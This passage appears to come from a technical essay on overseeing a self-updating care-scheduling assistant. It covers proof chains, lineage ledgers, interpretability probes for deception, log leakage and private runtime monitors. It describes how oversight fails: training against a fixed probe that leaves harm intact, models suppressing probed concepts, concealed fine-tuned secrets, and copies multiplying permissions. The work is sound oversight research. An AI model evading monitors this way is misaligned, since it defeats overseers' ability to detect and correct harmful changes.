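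However, the full system ran without the gate for harness edits, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for the rest. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept the control's configuration throughout, yet it fixed 36 bugs, seven more than the control. Sengupta attributes this to chance. If so, chance can produce a bigger difference than the five bugs credited to the algorithms. With one run per configuration and no accepted edits, the experiment provides no evidence on whether such certificates keep a long series of edits safe.

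### One proof for the whole chain

By the following summer, the assistant's log will hold hundreds of proofs. A *recursive proof* lets the overseer check just one. On each night t, the operator proves this statement:

The operator knows a valid proof for last night's commitment c(t−1), and hidden states that match c(t−1) and c(t) and satisfy the policy P.

This is possible because verifying a proof is itself a computation, and the operator can prove that it ran that computation correctly. Tuesday's proof shows that Tuesday's update complied and that Monday's proof was valid. Monday's proof shows the same for Monday's update and Sunday's proof, and so on back to the approved version, whose commitment the overseer already holds. The latest proof covers the whole chain and stays about the same size however long the chain gets. Kaizen, the system for proofs of training, links training steps this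 way.

Recursion requires the operator to prove a run of the verifier every night as well as the update itself, so it works best with proof systems whose verifiers need little computation. *Folding* schemes reduce this work by combining tonight's claim with the accumulated earlier ones into a single claim of the same size. The operator then needs a full proof only when the overseer asks for one.

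A recursive proof establishes only what each step's statement contains. An operator can compress 96 valid proofs of rank-8 updates into one valid proof, and the matrix may still have changed completely. To enforce a limit on the total change, the chain has to carry values such as June's commitment and the sum of the update sizes so far. Each night's proof then also establishes that the new sum equals the old sum plus the size of that night's change and is still below 1, without revealing the sums or the size of the change to the overseer.

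If the equations omit a check, every later proof will have the same gap. The overseer should therefore keep the individual log entries, because she can't tell from the latest proof alone which night something went wrong. Formal security arguments also generally cover only short chains, and people who build practical systems assume that long ones are equally safe.

The company could also have more than one valid chain, because it could train two different adapters from Tuesday's version and produce a valid proof for each.

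### Copies, rollbacks and replacements

Suppose that in July the company opens a branch in a second town and copies the assistant, which has permission to approve 100 hours of overtime in total. If both copies inherit that permission, they can approve 200 hours between them without either exceeding its limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar example to show why checking each new version separately is not enough. Permissions can also combine. If one copy may read care notes and the other may email outsiders, the two together can leak the notes, although neither could alone.

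Their solution is a ledger outside the agents' control and a gatekeeper that checks it before any action with outside effects. Each new version is a *generation* with its own number, one parent and a fixed share of the permissions. When an agent forks, the ledger retires the parent and activates the copies in a single step, and the copies divide what is left of the parent's share. If the original assistant had already approved 30 hours, the copies could get 40 and 30. Replacing one version with another works the same way. If activation and retirement were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions active.

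A rollback also creates a new generation, even if its files are identical to Monday's. The restored assistant needs a fresh approval, and it doesn't get back the overtime hours that later versions used. If an overseer revokes a version, all its descendants also lose their permissions. This applies even to a copy that was offline and received no message, because the gatekeeper checks the copy's list of ancestors the next time it tries to act. The copy can continue only with a new grant from an independent authority, and the old revocation stays on record.

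The log's entries already identify the version before each update and whoever approved it. To support these rules, the log also needs the following for each generation:

- its number and a complete list of its ancestors
- a hash of everything that affects its security, such as its code, choice of model, skills and memory rules
- the permissions and amounts it received, and how much it has used
- whether it is active, retired or revoked
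- evidence that the approver is independent of whoever proposed it.

When an assistant is copied, only some of its limits on learning have to be divided. Each copy can keep the full allowance of 1 for distance from June's version, because that limit applies to each assistant separately, although the two copies may end up 2 apart. The error budget has to be split, because if each copy has a 5% chance of accepting a bad update, the chance that at least one does is up to 10%. Each copy should therefore get 2.5% to keep the total within 5%. The same rules would apply to the several versions of a harness that stopped the decline in *HarnessX*.

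Zhu and Wang prove that their rules prevent permissions from multiplying, provided that every relevant action goes through the gatekeeper and the records are authentic. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases through each of two interfaces, and handled 16 simulated crashes. A separate checker rejected all 28 histories that they had falsified. But Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify signatures or the identity of whoever sends a command. The rules also don't cover mergers. If the company combined the two towns' adapters into one, the result would have two parents and would need a new grant of permissions because it couldn't inherit both sets.

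## Can interpretability supply a summary that overseers can trust?

The proofs in the assistant's log put limits on numbers, such as the size of a change or the overtime hours that a copy may approve. An overseer usually cares about other things, such as whether the assistant has started telling families that no nurse is free when one is. Behavioural tests show how often this happens, but only on the requests she thought to try. Interpretability might let her look for the change inside the model, and the log could then include a field such as "no shift towards deception".

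### A direction for deception

A language model's activations at a given layer are a list of a few thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. If deceptive answers tend to produce points in one region and honest answers points in another, the arrow from the honest average to the deceptive average is a direction for deception. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced an automated way to find such directions for character traits and called them *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It tries several layers and keeps the direction that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations.

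To fill the log field, the overseer and the company would agree in June on a direction v, a layer and a set of test conversations. Each night the recorder would run the new version on those conversations, average its activations at that layer to get h(t), and compute

shift(t) = (h(t) − h(June)) · v / ‖v‖

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The log would contain the shift, or only whether it is below a limit.

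Suppose the activations have three numbers. Honest answers average (1, 1, 1) and deceptive ones (4, 1, 5), so v is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. The June version averages (2, 3, 1) on the test conversations and Tuesday's version averages (2.5, 1, 2). The difference is (0.5, −2, 1), so the shift is (1.5 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 1.1. With a limit of 0.5, Tuesday's update fails. The second number changed most, but it has no effect on the result because v is zero there.

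There is some evidence that such directions influence behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model that gave malicious answers to general questions after researchers trained it on one narrow task, deleting files by force. The training had moved the model along an "evil" direction. Adding that direction to a model's activations makes the model misbehave, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour. A log of trait shifts could reveal such an update even if the training data contained nothing about families or nurses.

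A direction can be active even when the model has no harmful goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that representing an outcome is different from wanting it. If the assistant learned to recognise callers who invent emergencies, it might represent deception more often and fail the check. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a trait in three ways: the projection onto its direction, a second model's rating of the first model's answers, and the first model's choices, such as how much money it shares. An overseer could use the last two to find out why an update failed the check.

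### How often a probe is wrong

A *linear probe* works much like a trait direction, but it is trained to separate labelled examples as well as possible. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four open models. The 450 training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On types of prompt that were not in the training data, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one 88–93% of the time. A classifier that used only the prompts' words did so 73% of the time.

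The probes' figure fell to 67–84% on prompts from another source, compared with 64% for the words alone. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in the first set, but it caught only 19–34% of those in the second.

Some of these errors would affect a lineage log less, because it compares two versions on the same conversations and any constant error cancels out. The limit of 0.5 still means little until the company measures how far the score moves on ordinary nights and how far it moves when the company deliberately trains a copy to mislead families. Both measurements should use conversations like the assistant's own.

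### A probe that stops working

A probe made in June also has to work on later versions of the model. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model, a chat version and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' accuracy on the original prompts changed by at most 3 percentage points. This was probably in part because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that trait directions from early in a model's training still steered the finished model.

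*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the opposite, with probes that fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. At ten batches a night, the assistant would reach that many steps in 150 nights, although steps that only adjust a small adapter may do less damage. Running the same texts through the model's earlier and later versions and fitting an *affine map* between the two sets of activations repaired the probes in all nine cases tested. Such a map multiplies each list of numbers by a matrix and adds a constant.

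This repair could make the log field useless. An ordinary least-squares fit makes the corrected average equal to the old average on the texts used for the fit. If the company fitted the map on the test conversations, the shift would be exactly zero, whatever the assistant had learned. Fitting it on unrelated texts would help, unless the training had added the same constant to the activations on every text, as narrow fine-tuning can do. From activations alone, an overseer may be unable to tell whether the assistant has moved along June's direction or the direction has come to mean something else. She therefore has to recheck the probe periodically against labelled examples of what the new version does, and the log should include the result.

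### A trait nobody thought to measure

The assistant might learn to give earlier slots to families who threaten to complain. If no direction on the overseer's list covers this, every check will pass. Some traits are also hard to put on the list. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract directions for some traits from a model, although a direction taken from a related fine-tuned version could be used instead.

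*Model diffing* avoids the list by comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences in their activations at each of the first five token positions. They translated these averages into related words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the words from its averages included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

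An AI agent then used this material to guess the purpose of the training. Asking the models up to five questions, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the material identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions. The first agent's detailed descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second agent's did so for 1%.

The method seems to have worked because each of these models had trained on one narrow subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated text as target text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The assistant's nightly conversations are already a mixture, and a company with something to hide could add more unrelated text. A comparison that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

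Newer methods describe the difference in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses two models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. On three models trained to give bad advice, an agent using these descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues and 1.80 for only questioning the models.

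In another test, the descriptions recovered the secret word from most of the models fine-tuned to conceal one. The positions that worked best came before the user's message, so a recorder could make this comparison without using any family's words. But the describer also mentioned "book" for every model, whatever its secret word was. The describer worked on lightly fine-tuned models but was unusable on one heavily retrained on code.

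A company that refuses access to activations could still let overseers compare outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for words that the new version of a model scores higher than the old version does, including on text unrelated to the training.

### The same rules, different actions

A summary can be tidy, and the record beneath it intact, without predicting what an agent will do. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight agents, small neural networks with the same design but different random seeds, to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Liu divided each of the four measurements that describe the cart and pole into four ranges. Each combination of ranges is a symbol, so every agent has the same 4⁴ = 256 possible symbols. A symbol and an action formed a rule if the agent took that action at least eight times and on at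 least 70% of its visits to the symbol. Each agent had between 100 and 145 rules.

All the hash chains in the records were valid, and Liu replayed more than 1.1 million recorded steps and got the same results. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a record, the checker rejected the copy at the first step. A compressed version reproduced the original exactly but was slightly larger than an ordinary zip file.

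The rule sets also looked alike. Liu measured overlap as the number of rules two agents share divided by the number that either has, and the average over all 28 pairs was 0.56. Liu also compared the behaviour of one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. Both agents had rules for 77 of the same symbols, and those rules never conflicted. Yet on 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's own runs, the two agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing the running agent's more common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

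Liu suggests two causes. One is that the symbols are coarse, so two agents can share a rule for a symbol and still differ on most of the states it covers. The 70% threshold makes this worse. If two agents each follow a shared rule 70% of the time and depart from it independently, they act alike only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

The other is that each agent behaved oddly in states the other agent typically visited. In its own runs, each pushed left and right about equally often. On 5,000 states from the second agent's runs, the first pushed in one direction 4,994 times, and on states from the first agent's runs, the second pushed in one direction every time. An agent that always makes the same choice will agree about half the time with one that splits its choices evenly. The trace accurately recorded the states each agent had visited, but it contained no evidence about what the agent would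 do in other states.

Liu found another problem when merging the eight rule sets into one policy. On a second task, swinging up a jointed arm, the rule sets overlapped by only 0.096. A policy that followed the most confident applicable rule scored −443, where −500 is the worst possible, while one that chose among the applicable rules at random scored −187. The rules described how the agents acted during training, when they picked actions partly by chance, but Liu was testing agents that always took their preferred action. With rules rebuilt from preferred actions, following the most confident rule scored −142 and choosing at random scored −234.

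On the pole task, the merged rules scored 206 out of 500. This beat the agent with the best training record, which scored 164, but four of the eight agents scored the full 500. A separate attempt to combine the agents by estimating the value of each action failed on both tasks.

Liu therefore argues that an audit should report six results separately, because an average would hide the failures: the integrity of the trace, exact reconstruction, the rules' coverage, agreement in behaviour, the quality of the merged policy, and the reliability of value estimates.

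The 51.4% figure comes from one pair of tiny networks on a toy task, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. But the assistant could have the same weakness. Two versions with identical log fields could give the same family different answers. Each field about meaning therefore needs an accompanying test on fresh requests, with the assistant configured as it is when it answers families.

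### Asking the agent

The assistant could also report on itself. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. In two small demonstrations, models accurately described hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. Such a description could go directly into a log if an overseer had reason to believe it.

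Conversation alone can't show whether a model is examining its own state or inventing a plausible answer. To distinguish the two, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to the model's activations in an unrelated exchange, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the most favourable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, in some cases before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the answers may be invented. Newer models may do better, since the most capable models in the study did best.

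Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan accept any accurate description of an internal state that the state itself helped to cause. Lindsey also requires that the model not work out the description from its own output, and that it internally represent the state as its own. The evidence for that last condition is only indirect.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that under the looser definition, a patient who reads a thermometer is introspecting about his fever. They argue that introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They tested whether four models could report their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their text is. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature,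 whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

The stricter definition suits an overseer, because a self-report is worth logging only if she couldn't get the same information as easily from a probe or another model. The assistant's nightly training can also change what it reports about itself. With a detection rate of 20%, "I notice no change" is almost worthless, but "I have started putting off families who write at night" would be a good reason to investigate. The log should therefore treat self-reports as possible reasons to investigate, never as grounds for passing an update.

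### Training against the measure

Fixing the direction in June stops the company from choosing a more flattering one later, but it also gives the company a fixed target to train against. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when models were trained against a fixed probe for harmfulness, the training loss fell to zero, meaning that the probe was fully satisfied, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary without removing the harmful behaviour, so a log based on that probe would have shown a pass.

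The results were much better when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. Harmful answers became much rarer, and in a separate experiment with another model, an honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes could still detect both traits about as well as before, so training on a model's internals need not prevent overseers from detecting these traits. However, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text.

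An overseer can look for this kind of evasion by training a new probe on the current version and comparing it with June's probe. If the new probe detects deception where the old one doesn't, the old one is no longer reliable. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a form of training that removed information from a model's activations altogether, so new probes could not find it either.

The feedback can also be accidental. In another of Liu's experiments, the pole-balancing agents had to follow their own rules during training. The rules then covered an average of 76% of later steps instead of 48%, but on the steps they covered, they matched the network's own choice 68% of the time instead of 89%. About two thirds of the evidence for the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced.

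Training meant to prevent unwanted traits can make the logged shift less informative. The textbook on human feedback describes adding a trait's direction during training so that the model doesn't have to move along it to fit the data. This affects the same quantity that the log measures. If the company uses this technique, the log should record it, and the overseer should rely on another measure.

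An agent might affect the reading without any training. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word was less strongly present in their activations when they were asked not to think about it, though still above its normal level. An agent that knew which direction the recorder measured might be able to lower its score somewhat.

### Proving a probe's verdict

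The overseer can't see the weights or activations, so she also has to trust that the recorder did the arithmetic correctly. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator proves each layer's computation in a language model separately and links the layers through commitments to the activations between them. To prove a probe's verdict, the operator would only have to prove in addition that the committed activations, projected onto v and averaged, give a shift below the limit.

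The additional work would be small, because projecting one list of activations takes as many multiplications as applying a single row of one of the model's matrices. The proof could also stop at the probe's layer, which would roughly halve the proof's total work if that layer is halfway through the model.

Liang and colleagues designed a method for proving a test score that could in principle prove a shift instead. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial language-model services and uses a commitment to fix the weights at publication. These systems prove what a model computed, but none of the three descriptions mentions a probe's result. *ExpProof* (2025), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations for confidential models, is perhaps the closest attempt.

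Such a proof could also make the target harder to train against. A trait direction is only a difference between two averages, so the company can prove that it calculated one correctly from June's committed weights and a given set of texts. The overseer would keep her honest and deceptive examples secret until the company had committed to Tuesday's weights. The company would then use them to calculate a new direction and prove Tuesday's shift along it. She would need substantially different examples each time, because similar texts produce similar directions.

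The proof would not improve her examples. If they are all outright lies, an assistant that misleads families by leaving out the free slot at 15:00 could still pass.

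## How much does an abstract log still give away?

The scheduling assistant's log shows in plain text when entries appeared, how many there were and which checks passed, even if every proof is sound and nobody ever opens a commitment. Readers can sometimes combine these facts to work out a value that a commitment should have hidden.

### Seven questions

The log for 9 June shows that the urgency score stayed within the cap of 80. In September the company lowers the cap to 70 and proves that the assistant would have broken the new rule that day. Neither statement contains the score, but together they show that the day's highest score was between 71 and 80, which leaves ten of the 101 possible values.

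An overseer who can choose the threshold needs at most seven questions to find the exact score. Each time, she picks a threshold that splits the remaining possible scores roughly in half, and the operator answers with a zero-knowledge proof about the committed score.

| Is the score above… | Answer | Values left |
|---|---|---|
| 49? | Yes | 50–100 |
| 75? | No | 50–75 |
| 62? | Yes | 63–75 |
| 68? | Yes | 69–75 |
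| 71? | Yes | 72–75 |
| 73? | No | 72–73 |
| 72? | No | 72 |

Each proof reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but twenty answers can distinguish more than a million values, enough to find the committed size of a weight change to about six digits. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) describes the general danger that, when a system keeps publishing results, an attacker can choose each question or influence the data in response to earlier answers. To limit this, the operator and the overseer can agree on the thresholds before the recorder commits to any values, and the log can record every later question about a commitment.

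Pass/fail verdicts on a fixed cap leak much less than exact scores. If the assistant breaks the cap on one day in a hundred, a daily verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, while identifying one of 101 equally likely scores takes about 6.7 bits. But readers learn almost nothing from each pass and much more from a rare fail, which reveals that a family had an emergency that day.

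A run of verdicts close to a limit can also reveal roughly how large a change was. In entry 411, an attempt failed on size, and the next attempt passed in entry 412. If a reader knows that the training script shrinks the change by 10% after a failure, they can tell that the adopted change was between 90% and 100% of the limit, so the commitment to its exact size hides very little.

### What the clock reveals

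On Tuesday afternoon, a neighbour sees a nurse hurry to the house where the father fell. If the log is public and shows a new memory entry at 15:20, she can guess whose it is, even though the entry contains only a commitment. If the log shows in October that the operator has destroyed that entry's salt, she may guess that the father has died or the family has changed provider.

A missing entry can be just as informative. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a system that shows the same signal at every step unless a hidden error occurs, in which case it shows nothing. Everything looks normal afterwards, but an observer who has counted the steps knows an error occurred.

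Writing entries on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened, keeps attackers from learning when updates occur. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) use a "nothing happened" symbol for this purpose in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*. The assistant's recorder could write 50 entries an hour and fill the unused ones with commitments to an empty value. At the average of 524 bytes that Shah and Kathrotia measured for their records, this would take about 230 MB a year. If the assistant made more than 50 updates in an hour, the extra entries would have to wait until the next hour.

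### Catching faults while keeping secrets

A missing entry can leak a family's emergency, but it can also be useful evidence of a fault in the recorder. Engineers have an exact theory of when a record can expose faults and still keep secrets. It covers *discrete event systems*, which move between separate states as events occur, and assumes an outsider who knows how the system works but sees only some of the events.

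The theory has two main concepts, whose history Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018) recount in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*. Sampath and colleagues defined *diagnosability* in 1995 while studying heating and ventilation systems, where valves get stuck in places that are hard to reach and there are few sensors. *Opacity* came from work on cryptographic protocols about ten years later. If P(s) is what an observer sees of a run s, the definitions are:

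- A fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once n more events have followed the fault, every run that looks the same to the observer also contains the fault.
- A secret is opaque if, for every run s that reaches a secret state, there is a run t that does not, with P(t) = P(s).

The observer becomes certain of every fault within a fixed delay, but never becomes certain of the secret. Bollig gives an example of a system that always reveals an error eventually, but can look normal for any length of time first. Bollig's basic definition counts this system as diagnosable, while the 1995 definition does not. Without a fixed delay, an overseer would get only weak assurance, as with an audit that is certain to happen but has no date.

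The small system below has both properties. The secret is that a family has an emergency, and the fault is that someone has loaded an unapproved adapter.

| State | What happens | Log entry | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Nothing urgent | Pass | Calm |
| Calm | An emergency begins | Pass | Emergency |
| Emergency | The emergency continues | Pass | Emergency |
| Emergency | The emergency ends | Pass | Calm |
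| Calm or Emergency | Someone loads an unapproved adapter | None | Tampered |
| Tampered | The recorder checks the adapter | Fail | Tampered |

The next entry after the fault is always "fail", so the overseer learns of the fault at once. She can never learn of an emergency from the log, because an assistant that was calm until someone tampered with it could have produced any series of passes and fails.

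If one row is changed so that staff can load an unapproved adapter only during an emergency, by using an override, then a "fail" proves that there was an emergency. Different log entries couldn't prove the fault while hiding the emergency, because an overseer who is certain of the fault can also be certain of the emergency that must have come before it.

The changed system still satisfies what *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) calls *current-state opacity*, because by the time the overseer sees "fail", the assistant has left the secret state and is in the tampered one. *Infinite-step opacity* is stricter and requires that the observer can never work out, even much later, that the system was in a secret state. A lineage log needs this stricter version because people can reread it years afterwards.

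The conflict is clearest when the fault and the secret are the same event, as with the urgency cap. A score above 80 breaks the policy and means a family is in trouble. Bollig defines both properties by what the observer knows. Diagnosability requires that whenever the event happens, she eventually knows it has happened, while opacity requires that she never knows this. Both can be true only if the event never happens.

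A violation in an agent's log therefore can't be secret from the person who has to detect it. The company could show the verdict on urgency to the overseer and hide it from everyone else, since opacity depends on who is observing. It could also publish one combined verdict for all four clauses of the policy. A "fail" would then prove that the assistant had broken the policy, but not that it had broken the urgency cap, provided that another clause could have failed instead. The overseer would have to investigate to find out which clause had failed.

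Yin describes other ways to make a system opaque, such as preventing revealing behaviour, publishing fewer events, and editing what observers see. Editing won't work for an audit log, which can't contain false entries. The company could publish fewer events, but it has to assume that outsiders know its rule for withholding entries. If it withheld entries only during emergencies, outsiders could infer an emergency from any gap in the log.

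Opacity is also a weak guarantee because it requires only that an innocent explanation exist, however unlikely. If 999 of 1,000 fails came from emergencies, the emergencies would still count as opaque. Researchers have developed versions that measure probabilities, but Lafortune and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide some of the resulting questions.

Opacity is also harder to check than diagnosability. A system is not diagnosable if even one faulty run can keep looking like a fault-free one, and known methods search for such a pattern efficiently. Proving opacity requires showing that every secret run has an innocent counterpart that looks the same in the log. The standard method tracks every set of states the system might be in, and a system with 30 states has about a billion such sets. Nobody could write out a language model's weights as a system of this kind, so the company would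 have to apply the theory to a simple model of the recorder and its entries.

### Running totals with noise

An overseer may also want statistics, such as how many messages the assistant has treated as urgent so far this year. A rising share could be an early sign that its behaviour is changing. But if the company published the exact total after every message, anyone could compare consecutive totals and see which messages the assistant had treated as urgent.

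*Differential privacy* limits what a published statistic can reveal about any one event by adding random noise. Let x and x′ be two histories that differ in a single message, and let M be the method that produces the published figures. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

With ε = 1, changing one message can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Early work covered only figures published once. Dwork and colleagues and, independently, Chan, Shi and Song (2010) showed how to publish a running total after every event, a setting called *continual observation*.

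The care company might handle about a million messages a year, or 2,900 a day. Each counts as 1 if the assistant treats it as urgent and 0 if not. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with scale b and variance 2b². The company could add noise of scale 1 to each message's value and then sum the results. After 2^20 messages (1,048,576), the noise in the total would have a variance of about 2.1 million and a standard error of about 1,450. Adding separate noise to each running total would be far worse, because one early message affects all the later totals and the noise would need a scale of about a million.

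The binary-tree method reduces the error by adding noise to blocks of messages. It divides the year into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 2^19 messages. To get the total for the first 13 messages, the company adds the noisy counts for messages 1–8, messages 9–12 and message 13. For the whole year, the calculation is as follows:

- There are 20 block sizes, so each message is in 20 blocks. To hide its effect on all of them, each block needs noise of scale 20, which has a variance of 2 × 20² = 800.
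- Any total below 2^20 messages needs at most 20 blocks, so its variance is at most 20 × 800 = 16,000.
- The standard error is therefore at most √16,000, or about 126.

If 3% of messages are urgent, the year's total is about 31,000, and an error of 126 is only 0.4% of it. A single day's count would be about 86, which is no larger than the noise, so the same figures would be nearly useless for one day.

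Newer methods have smaller errors. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, replace the tree with a combination of blocks found partly by numerical search. The main term of their formula gives a standard error of about 25 for a million messages. But Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that the expected largest error over the whole period must grow at least in proportion to (log n)²/ε, where n is the number of steps. The tree method already achieves this rate, so a better method can reduce the error only by a constant factor. This lower bound holds even if the company has the whole year's data before it publishes anything.

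These figures are for protecting one message, which Dwork and colleagues call *event-level privacy*. A family that writes 200 times a year gets much less protection, although it probably has the most to hide. Protecting all 200 messages as well as the tree protects one would take 200 times as much noise. The standard error would then be about 25,000, which would make the total almost worthless.

Dwork and colleagues also consider someone who breaks into the machine or obtains its contents with a subpoena. Their counter is *pan-private*, which means that its memory contains noise too, so a single look inside reveals little more than the published totals. A counter that withstands k break-ins must have an error of at least about √k, so protecting against more of them makes the totals less accurate.

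### Why noise cannot certify a perfect record

Some policy clauses allow no exceptions, such as the ban on health records in the training data. A differentially private count of violations can't show that the company followed such a rule, because the noise is meant to hide the difference between no violations and one.

No differentially private method can issue a certificate that rules out even a single violation. Suppose a company with no violations receives the certificate 95% of the time. With ε = 1, changing one event can divide this probability by at most about 2.7, so a company with exactly one violation must still receive the certificate at least 35% of the time. If a company with one violation could never receive it, the same limit would mean that a company with no violations could never receive it either.

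A larger ε would allow a stricter certificate. But to reduce the cheating company's chance of getting the certificate to 1%, ε would have to be at least 4.6. A single message could then make some published results 95 times as likely, which leaves barely any privacy. The company should therefore use exact zero-knowledge proofs for rules without exceptions and accept that the verdict itself is public, but noisy totals are better for trends.

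### A monitor that cannot see the data

The day's highest urgency score isn't enough to check some rules, such as a ten-minute limit on scores above 70. An outside monitor could check these rules as the messages arrive. Watching a running system for rule violations is called *runtime verification*, and several groups have found ways to do it without showing the monitor the data.

*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) adapts a technique called *garbled circuits*. In the simpler version, the company and the monitor both know the rule, which is written as a circuit of basic logic gates. The company picks two random strings for each wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's table so that the strings for the gate's two inputs unlock only the matching output string. The monitor receives the strings for the real data and works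 through the circuit, but it can't tell which strings stand for 0 and which for 1. It learns the meaning of only the final output string, which shows whether the assistant broke the rule.

The rule may also need a memory, such as how many minutes the score has been above 70. The strings for this memory become inputs to the next round, so the monitor can carry it forward without being able to read it. In each round after the setup, the company sends one message and the monitor learns one bit.

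A more complex version also hides the rule from the company, so that the company can't aim for it. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of English hospitals, some of which neglected patients while meeting financial targets. But hiding the rule brings back the problem of chosen thresholds. An overseer could write a rule whose cap falls by one each round. If the score stayed at 72, the first violation would come when the cap reached 71, and she would know the score. To prevent this, she could commit to the rule beforehand and have someone independent approve it.

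Another approach uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) uses it to check simulated blood-sugar readings against medical rules. A patient's device sends encrypted readings to a server, which applies its secret rule and returns an encrypted verdict. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) extends the method to rules about real-valued measurements. Only the owner of the data can read the verdict. That suits patients, but in an audit the owner would be the care company, and the overseer would have to trust the company's report of the result.

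*Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) makes monitoring much faster by dividing the monitor among several computers. The company splits each value into random pieces and sends one to each computer. It could split a score of 72 into 200, 45 and 83, which add up to 328, or 72 after subtracting 256. Any two pieces look random without the third. The computers can add scores by each working on its own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them.

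| Method | Who learns the verdict | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (Banno and colleagues) | Owner of the data | Up to 24 seconds for blood-sugar rules |
| Garbled circuits with a hidden rule (Henzinger and colleagues) | Monitor | 0.23–0.30 seconds for small rules; 19–20 seconds for larger ones |
| Several computers (Karimi and colleagues) | Both sides | 0.06–1.3 seconds |

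The assistant receives a message about every 30 seconds on average, so all of these speeds would be fast enough for simple rules. The homomorphic method becomes impractical for rules that require tracking a lot of information. One of the larger rules in the tests compares how many employees of two types are in a building. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that Banno's method would take ten hours per step for this rule, because it needs a separate state for every combination of the two numbers.

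The two faster methods assume that everyone follows the protocol, though some may try to learn more from what they receive. Neither method checks that the company sends the real scores, so the overseer would still need an independent recorder. The fastest method also requires the monitor's computers not to collude against the company. Karimi and colleagues describe a design that keeps the data private if even one computer is honest, but in their tests any two of the three computers could have combined their pieces to read the data.

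These methods hide everything except the verdicts and the number of steps, but the verdicts can still leak information, and more detailed verdicts leak more. *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) uses garbled circuits to calculate *robustness*, a measure of how much room a system has before it breaks a rule. If a rule caps a score at 80 and the score peaks at 72, the usual measure of robustness is 8, and anyone who knows the cap can subtract 8 from it to get the peak score.

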